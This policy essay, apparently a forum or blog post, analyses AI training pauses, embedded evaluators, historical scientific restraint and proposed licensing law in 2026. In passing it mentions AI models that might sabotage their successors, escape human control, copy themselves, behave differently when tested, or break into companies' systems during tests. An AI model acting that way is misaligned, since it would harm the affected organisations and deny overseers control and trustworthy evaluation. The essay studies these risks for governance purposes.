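Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would now use its computing power to post-train them, as it would have done anyway. The three runs that METR found make this suspicion reasonable. Delaying pretraining does not stop post-training or smaller experiments, so a company can keep most of its chips and researchers busy. Another reader replied that a fake pause announced so publicly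 would probably provoke an employee to expose it. That makes an outright lie unlikely, but a real delay could still have come at a convenient time for the company.

The waiting period is meant to last beyond January. A newly trained model that advances the frontier cannot work on future models for 14 days, though it can do safety research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Freedom Bunker reports that he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. UNN attributes the shorter 14-day wait to competition and to investors who want new models quickly.

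The length of the wait matters a great deal at Anthropic's present speed. If a new model finishes training every month or two, a 14-day wait delays its use in building the next one by perhaps a quarter to a half of that interval. A wait of 60 to 90 days would usually last until the next model was finished, so a model could not help build its immediate successor unless the company slowed down. Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time, but the version of its proposal that it has adopted gives researchers two weeks to find out whether a model would sabotage its successors.

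### Evaluators inside the company

Most of the pauses in the table are known only from the companies' own statements. Embedded evaluators could verify such claims. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

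METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has planned two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less but can still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report.

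Anthropic reached these terms with difficulty. Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch them work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By mid-October OpenAI had not presented a plan for embedded evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

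METR's study of the speed of research at Anthropic, a separate project that began before the embedding, shows that access can be useful even with heavy redactions. METR compared the private and public versions of the August risk report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody outside could have discovered this from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lists which important evidence the evaluators could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, though they still cannot check the conclusions.

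Karpf's worry about who pays the evaluators applies to some of them more than others. The companies do not pay METR, which is funded by donations and some public money. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. An evaluator would find it awkward to publish a damning report on such a large business partner of its parent company.

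Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks, the comparison Anthropic uses, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people would struggle to read everything a company of Anthropic's size produces, but they could much more easily establish whether a large pretraining run had started before January, because such a run occupies many chips for weeks. Checking a pause may be one of the tasks embedded evaluators are best suited to.

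### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes the accord as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The accord has no legal force, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

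The accord's main value is that it includes companies that had promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI. If all six signatories let in competent auditors, each would know more about how the others behave. But auditors and committees check whether a company follows its own rules, and those rules may let it train as fast as it likes. A signatory that breaks the accord also risks little besides embarrassment and perhaps Trump's displeasure.

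Anthropic's reaction to the signing shows how far the industry still was from slowing down. Calvin's list includes a comment the company made afterwards, that "you can't do safety from second place". This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that a company can still drive a race to the top from behind, though less powerfully. If the comment reflects company policy, Anthropic will accept delays only if it can keep its lead, which is roughly what version 3.0 allows.

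### What rivals did meanwhile

Google did not wait, and made four releases in the autumn. It claims that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that Amodei wants to slow. Google also had incidents of its own. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test.

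These releases show that Anthropic's delay did not lead Google, its strongest competitor, to hold back its products. They do not prove that Google was careless. A model released in November finished training some time earlier, and Google may have paused work that nobody outside the company knows about. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same reasoning, a rival that keeps working during such a delay could make up a good part of Anthropic's lead, or extend its own.

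### How much restraint is this?

A developer that cared only about speed would have done little of this. OpenAI had a finished model with a release planned for October and did not sell it. Anthropic delayed its next model while Google was competing hard, and it had no accident to explain. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei adds other sacrifices, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations left it little choice.

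It is harder to tell how much the November delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, and the stock had been trading for less than two weeks. Still, investors evidently did not panic over six weeks without pretraining. Either they thought the delay would barely harm the business, or they valued the caution. In both cases, Anthropic had more room to slow down than the usual talk of competitive pressure implies.

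The delay was also small compared with the acceleration that METR found. If the company had made no progress for six weeks of a year and progressed at 1.9 times the old rate for the other 46, it would still have made about 1.7 times its old yearly progress. Only pretraining stopped, so the delay probably reduced progress by less than this. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and gaining even one year would take about nine such delays.

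A forum reader called RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to go further alone. In his example, superintelligence has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping for good would then be a mistake, because a rival would take Anthropic's place. His numbers are illustrative and assume that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, which is the point in dispute. But even on his assumptions, a delay can be worthwhile. If it lowered Anthropic's chance of being first from 30% to 25%, the overall chance of a good outcome would fall by one percentage point. The delay would offset this if it raised the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic came first from 80% to 84%. His argument therefore counts against quitting, but not against delays much longer than six weeks if the company uses them well.

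The case against relying on voluntary pauses is that companies can change their promises when keeping them becomes difficult. In 2023, when it had little to lose, Anthropic promised to stop. It withdrew the promise in 2026, when automated research was close and the promise might soon have mattered. Apart from GPT-6.1 Astra, the pauses since then have been temporary, and the companies alone chose their scope and length. Anthropic did delay its next model in November without waiting for verified action by its rivals, which was more than its own statements required. The delay is some evidence that it does not disregard the danger. Its precautions look careful compared with Google's autumn releases, but less so compared with its own 2023 policy.

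OpenAI complained that it paused in September without knowing what standards its rivals followed. Such secrecy is another weakness of voluntary pauses. It makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts, and gives a company that wants to carry on an excuse to do so. OpenAI responded by publishing how its models' perplexity has changed over time and proposing this measure, alongside other tests, as a basis for shared thresholds. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and better models have lower perplexity.

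The company calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ. It takes little computation and is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and splits it into tokens the same way. But, like any measure of average error, it is a poor guide to a model's particular skills. It could also miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, including a tendency to cheat. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since it wants permission to pass the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI and its rivals would also have to trust each other's published figures.

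## Earlier cases in which scientists held back or checked first

Physicists and biologists had to decide whether to run possibly catastrophic experiments long before AI developers did. Before the first atomic explosion, and before a powerful new particle collider started up, physicists tried to show by calculation that neither could cause a catastrophe. Biologists could not calculate their risks this way, and on three occasions they held back instead.

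### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists was discussing nuclear weapons at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more reactions, the whole atmosphere might burn. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski then did a more thorough calculation.

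Burning nitrogen produces energy, but electrons in the hot gas radiate energy away, and a fire can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. A 1946 report by three of the bomb project's scientists, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that the losses always exceed the gains. Even when the scientists deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains in the worst case, at roughly 100 billion degrees. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. The scientists still wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

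Retellings of this story usually say that the scientists put the chance of disaster at three in a million, a number that comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million, and that the calculation gave slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. A historian interviewed for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* gives three in ten million, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives three in 100,000 while calling the story apocryphal. The highest of these figures is a hundred times the lowest. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. The 1946 report supports him insofar as it compares energies and gives no probability.

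The anecdote is therefore poor evidence of how much risk the scientists were willing to take. It is much clearer that they took the question seriously and that Bethe considered it settled before the July 1945 test.

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar calculation, according to PC Gamer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which he wrote with three students, proposes a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. Estimating it would require measuring how often weaker systems succeed in supervising stronger ones, and Tegmark and his students acknowledge that this needs more realistic tests than theirs. The risk would also recur with each such system built. If each had a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of ten would escape is nearly 10%.

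### A collider and the chance of a mistake

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. CERN commissioned a safety review in 2003 and another in 2008.

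The second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relies mainly on evidence from cosmic rays. Over billions of years, more than 3 × 10^22 of these particles from space have hit the Earth with at least as much energy as an LHC collision, without destroying it. That is equivalent to running the LHC's entire planned programme about 100,000 times.

This argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates is moving very fast and might pass through the Earth, while a black hole made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues reply that such small black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, most would have an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped billions of them without harm. If they were also neutral, very dense stars would have stopped them and been destroyed, yet astronomers can still see such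 stars.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, is more critical of how CERN reached its conclusion. The 2003 review had relied on black holes evaporating, which nobody has observed. A later review relied on a paper about eight particular white dwarf stars, and a CERN committee then described that review as "proof". Michelangelo Mangano helped to write both the paper and the later review, and four of that review's five authors worked at CERN. AI companies' assessments of their own models raise a similar problem, but physicists outside CERN could check its argument against public observations.

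Mangano has also spoken of a probability below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a number means little, because the chance that it is wrong is so much larger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the point as a formula:

risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

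Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the possible flaw adds a risk of one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported risk, so nearly all of the true risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Experts do make serious mistakes. An influential safety analysis for RHIC, an earlier American collider, took about 30 steps to reach its result. The machine had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety case treated the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that no one would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. After their correction, the risk was still tiny. In 1954, a bomb test released 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 that its designers at Los Alamos expected, because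 they had overlooked a reaction in one kind of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though no argument is certain. Nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, for example, so dropping it is no more suspicious than holding on to it. Several independent arguments also leave less room for error than one, and Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's safety case for having several. In 2008 they still thought it needed more work. The LHC started up that September and no disaster followed, but there would almost certainly have been no disaster even if the risk had been one in a million, which would be unacceptably high.

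The formula makes little difference to someone who already puts the risk from AI at 10%, but it matters a great deal to Amodei's claim that careful developers can make the risks very small. If a developer's safety argument had a 10% chance of being flawed, and there were a 5% chance of catastrophe if it was, the risk would be at least 0.5%, however small the developer's own estimate. Those numbers are invented, but METR has already found one of Anthropic's arguments inadequately supported. The cosmic-ray argument also has no equivalent for AI, because no natural process has been producing superintelligence harmlessly for billions of years.

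*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, like AI developers, had no large statistical trials. The paper offers this example in reply to developers who might say it is unfair to demand a calculation that nobody can do.

### Three pauses in biology

The table compares the conditions under which biologists held back.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Editing embryos for pregnancy, since 2015 |
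|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory | A limited number of specialised virus laboratories | A gene-editing scientist with the help of a fertility clinic |
| Commercial value at the time | Mostly in the future, though Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974 | Very little | Potentially large, but many countries forbid it |
| How a breach might come to light | Colleagues and published papers | Grant records, for US-funded work only | Colleagues, trial registers and the births themselves |

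Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. It was very difficult to make until Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, discovered that an enzyme called EcoRI made the process easy, as Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* explains. In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria genes from animal viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. The following February, about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California, along with journalists and scientists from companies such as Merck, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated danger, and to keep postponing the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement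 into official guidelines in 1976.

Safety improved during the pause. Researchers bred bacteria so weak that they could hardly live outside a laboratory. Before biologists could go ahead with some experiments, they had to meet an NIH requirement that no more than one in 100 million of the bacteria survive outside the lab.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) states that everyone observed the moratorium. That seems to be true of university laboratories, where a breach would have been hard to publish. The later guidelines were followed less closely. In 1977 it emerged that a team in San Francisco had cloned a gene with materials the NIH had not yet approved. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Scientists who worked openly could see what their peers were doing, but not secret military research.

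*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents Asilomar as proof that high-risk research can proceed under careful controls, and quotes Berg's statement that 33 years of experiments had produced no reported incident. There would also have been no incidents if the experiments had never been very dangerous. The NIH came to think that many of them weren't very dangerous, and began relaxing its rules in 1978. The pause still looks reasonable, because nobody knew this in 1974 and waiting a few months delayed science very little.

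Gain-of-function research alters viruses to learn what might make them more infectious or deadly. In 2011, two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs in federal laboratories, the US government suspended funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The suspension first affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue.

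This pause was easy to enforce because the government stopped paying for the work. It did not bind foreign or privately funded laboratories. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review of risky proposals. The pause produced a review procedure and a long study of risks and benefits, but no technical advance comparable to the weakened bacteria. Only a handful of projects went through the new review in its early years, and the debate continued. In May 2025 Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials wrote a stricter policy.

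Restraint on editing human embryos has lasted longer. A cheap gene-editing tool called CRISPR made such editing feasible, and in 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Shenzhen scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A journalist had found his trial in a public register. Several scientists abroad had known something of his plans, but none had warned the public. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

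Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and the restraint continued after the breach. Editing methods have since become more precise. Experiments have also shown that CRISPR can make an embryo lose whole chromosomes, which is a good reason to have waited. But commercial pressure is growing. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

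### Applying the comparison to AI

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that "restraint is not radical" and lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. She gives particular weight to the genetic modification of people, because countries have mostly avoided it without a treaty, even though it might make them more competitive. Cloning is also a good example, because *WIRED* magazine was telling its readers in the late 1990s to get used to it, as Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability*.

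Grace's list refutes the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. It is weaker evidence of how often restraint succeeds, because she did not set out to count the failures. One of her examples also supports the case against restraint. US regulators prevented human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills 500,000 people a year. If a vaccine was achievable, that caution may have led to a great many deaths.

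In some ways AI training is easier to restrain than the biology was. Frontier training takes a lot of money and a data centre that is hard to hide, and a handful of companies do most of it. He Jiankui needed only a small team, and Berg's letter had to persuade laboratories all over the world. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread, because copying takes less skill and the benefits are already obvious. A government has only a few companies to deal with before a model exists, but may have thousands of users to deal with once the weights leak.

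Money makes restraint harder in AI. The biologists who held back in 1974 were postponing papers, and the first products of genetic engineering were years away, whereas frontier developers would be postponing their main source of income. Quartz adds that AI companies tend to be secretive, which makes it harder for colleagues to notice a breach than it was in the 1970s. Governments also want AI for their armed forces, and the Soviet programme shows that a military programme may ignore an agreement among scientists. A single breach could also do more harm. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, counting one born later, while one developer that ignored a pause on superintelligence might endanger everyone.

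Critics of the comparison doubt that Asilomar is a good model even where it fits. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out that the Future of Life Institute followed the same pattern as the biologists, with an invitation-only conference, a set of principles and then a call for a pause in which experts would write the rules. They think it also copied the faults of Asilomar, where the organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering people largely off the agenda, so the experts chose which dangers counted. This is a strong objection to letting AI companies or their critics settle the terms of a pause among themselves, but a much weaker one to a pause that a legislature imposes. Including more people can also make agreement harder. Participants at the fiftieth anniversary meeting in 2025 failed to agree on a joint statement, Bossu (2025) reports in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*.

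People can also choose whichever precedent suits them. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* cites predictions of catastrophe that did not come true and concludes that fears about AI deserve similar scepticism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons with nuclear weapons, reports that scholars worry about generalising from a single case and about biases in the historical record. It suggests that such comparisons can provide useful warnings, and that people often learn from the differences between the cases.

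The most useful difference between Asilomar and AI is probably that AI has no agreed safety test. The moratorium could end at Asilomar after seven months because biologists could say what would make an experiment acceptable, and could soon measure whether a strain of bacteria was weak enough (one survivor in 100 million). If AI developers paused now, they would have to spend part of the pause working out what result would justify ending it.

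## Licensing and mandatory testing in law

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability. This was about two months after the open letter calling for a pause by OpenAI and other companies. The agency would set safety standards and revoke the licences of developers that broke them. The standards would include tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would check compliance.

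That July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that ordinary product rules might fail for three reasons: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm, and capabilities spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. They recommended that governments first set standards and require developers to report their work, then enforce the standards with penalties or licences. A licence could cover release alone or development as well, but they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest work. The risk of theft is the best reason to license training as well as release.

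Altman did not stick to his proposal, and OpenAI's support for regulation has roughly followed the federal government's. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. A year later OpenAI was asking for a binding national framework with mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

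### How a licence to train would work

Suppose the law requires a licence for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer can calculate the total in advance, so it knows months ahead that it has to apply. If the law also counts reinforcement learning, the developer must estimate that compute too.

In its application, the developer would describe the run, how it will protect the weights, who will have access to them and what results would make it stop. Evidence of safety is difficult to provide because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer can submit tests of its previous model, experiments on smaller ones, and the results of hired hackers' attempts to break into its systems. But a good result from the previous model is weak evidence about the next. A sensible regulator would therefore grant permission in stages. It might let the developer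 train to 10^26 FLOP, test the partly trained model, and repeat the test at 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26.

The effect of licensing depends largely on whether a developer may proceed when the regulator doesn't answer. In US drug law, a company may begin human trials 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, whereas the builder of a nuclear power station has to wait for approval. An overworked AI regulator would let risky training runs through under the drug rule and delay safe ones under the nuclear rule, which could turn licensing into an unofficial pause.

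Once training began, inspectors would check the computing records, the logs of what the model did and the security of the weights. Annual visits would be little use at a company that finishes a new model every month or two. Evaluators working permanently inside the company, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic by agreement, would be more likely to notice that a training run had exceeded its licence.

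If the developer broke the conditions, the regulator could revoke the licence and stop the run. The partly trained weights would still exist and pose some danger, so the duty to guard or delete them would have to continue after the licence ended.

### What existing laws require

The table compares the main rules that governments and legislatures have written or considered since 2023.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Stage at which it applies | Status in December 2026 |
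|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report planned runs, security measures and test results to the government | Before and during training, but only as reporting | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Protect the model, write a safety plan, be able to shut it down, undergo audits | Before training and before release | Vetoed in September 2024 |
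| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, including later training; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report serious incidents | Mainly release, with some reporting on internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 53, but with less time to report incidents | Mainly release | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
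| Illinois' SB 315 | Aimed at frontier developers | Transparency about safety | No licence to train | Passed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the weights | Sale in the EU, though notification can fall due during training | Enforceable since August 2026 |

None of the rules in force lets an official refuse permission for a training run. California's SB 1047 would have come closest, though it would not have required developers to get approval before a run. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed adequate protection against theft and a way to shut everything down, including the training. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to intervene if a violation caused serious harm or put public safety in imminent danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly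 because he thought smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires a developer to publish a safety framework. The developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking the framework, but it writes the framework itself. Anthropic supported this law, RAISE and SB 315, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, classes all three as transparency legislation. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have created paperwork and missed the main dangers, whereas disclosure would supply evidence for better rules later. That approach was reasonable if legislators could act quickly on that evidence, but Amodei now worries that governments are at least a year behind.

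The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw the model from the European market. However, the AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore keep training a model it had no prospect of selling in Europe, though the possible loss of European customers might still make it more careful.

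The choice of threshold makes a large difference. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold but only 38% of the American ones. Meta passed 10^25 roughly a quarter of the way through training, after about 4.1 trillion of 15.6 trillion tokens. To reach 10^26, it would have needed to train the same network on about 41 trillion. Even in Europe, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and by then Llama 3.1 will be three years old.

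### The administration's voluntary tests

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026). Sixteen months later, his administration was preparing its own testing system because Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software.

An early draft of Trump's executive order would have made testing mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump called off its signing on 21 May because he feared it would endanger America's lead. The order he signed on 2 June asks companies to submit their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. It also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,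 or permitting requirement", as quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had lobbied against the earlier draft, called the shorter period a game changer because companies could comply without delaying their products. He expected the tests to cover only models with a large jump in hacking ability.

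The order has no compute threshold. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the standard is sensible. The benchmark ignores biological weapons and loss of control, and officials can apply it only to a model that already exists. The agencies had until 1 August to write the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). They finished it that month, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it.

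Six companies signed the White House Accord later in September, promising to monitor models during both training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, though the accord is still voluntary.

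Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is due to deliver recommendations around the beginning of February. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter includes considering whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

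Its head, Jay Clayton, seems to favour such a duty. He pointed to Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. In remarks reported by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said that a developer whose product hacks a website is responsible for it. Mandatory reporting would have been useful in 2026, when some incidents stayed secret for months. It would let officials see a pattern sooner but would not by itself allow them to stop anything.

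### From aircraft certificates to a veto over training

Eight days after the June order, Amodei proposed a much more extensive system, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

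Anthropic published a framework with the essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Llama 3.1 405B would count, even though it falls below every American threshold in the table.

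The comparison between mandatory AI testing and aviation testing is imperfect because an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may recognise a test and behave differently. The June proposal also dealt mainly with the release of models, and covered training and internal use only through security standards and incident reports.

In his November essay Amodei moved to an earlier stage. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five elements he wants in any federal law. Three of them concern assessment and testing:

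- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
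- Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.

The second is the most significant because it would give the US government a legal power to stop a training run for safety reasons. It is not quite a licence, since a developer could begin training without permission and the government would have to intervene to stop it. This is faster for developers, but it puts more pressure on the regulator to notice a problem in time. The risk assessment at the start of training could serve as the warning if the law required the developer to send it to the regulator and wait a few weeks for a reply.

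Amodei wrote in June that more aggressive measures might become necessary if AI began to look more like nuclear material than like aircraft, but that legislators should not act too early. Five months later he asked for a veto over training. His change of mind is a good argument for giving a regulator broad powers to tighten its rules as the evidence changes, because a law that prescribed only his June measures would already have been too weak for him.

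Zvi supports independent audits of the risk assessments but does not see how to write a requirement that would prevent xAI or Meta from complying only on paper. He has the same worry about mandatory testing, since the leading companies already test their models before release. A law needs to specify what result is unacceptable, who decides, and what the developer must then stop doing. Amodei would give the government the power to act but leaves the standard to be written, and most of the lobbying would probably be over that standard.

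He also wants the new rules to be a minimum. States could go further in most areas, and a company that followed the rules could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care. In June, Anthropic had been more willing to let Congress override state laws, as long as the federal rules were at least as strict. That month, a bipartisan draft in Congress proposed temporarily overriding certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026).

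Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate because they have seen what inaction led to.

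### What a compute threshold misses

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning and distillation can each make a small model outperform a much larger one. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training Llama took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. A threshold set between those figures would have covered only the weaker model.

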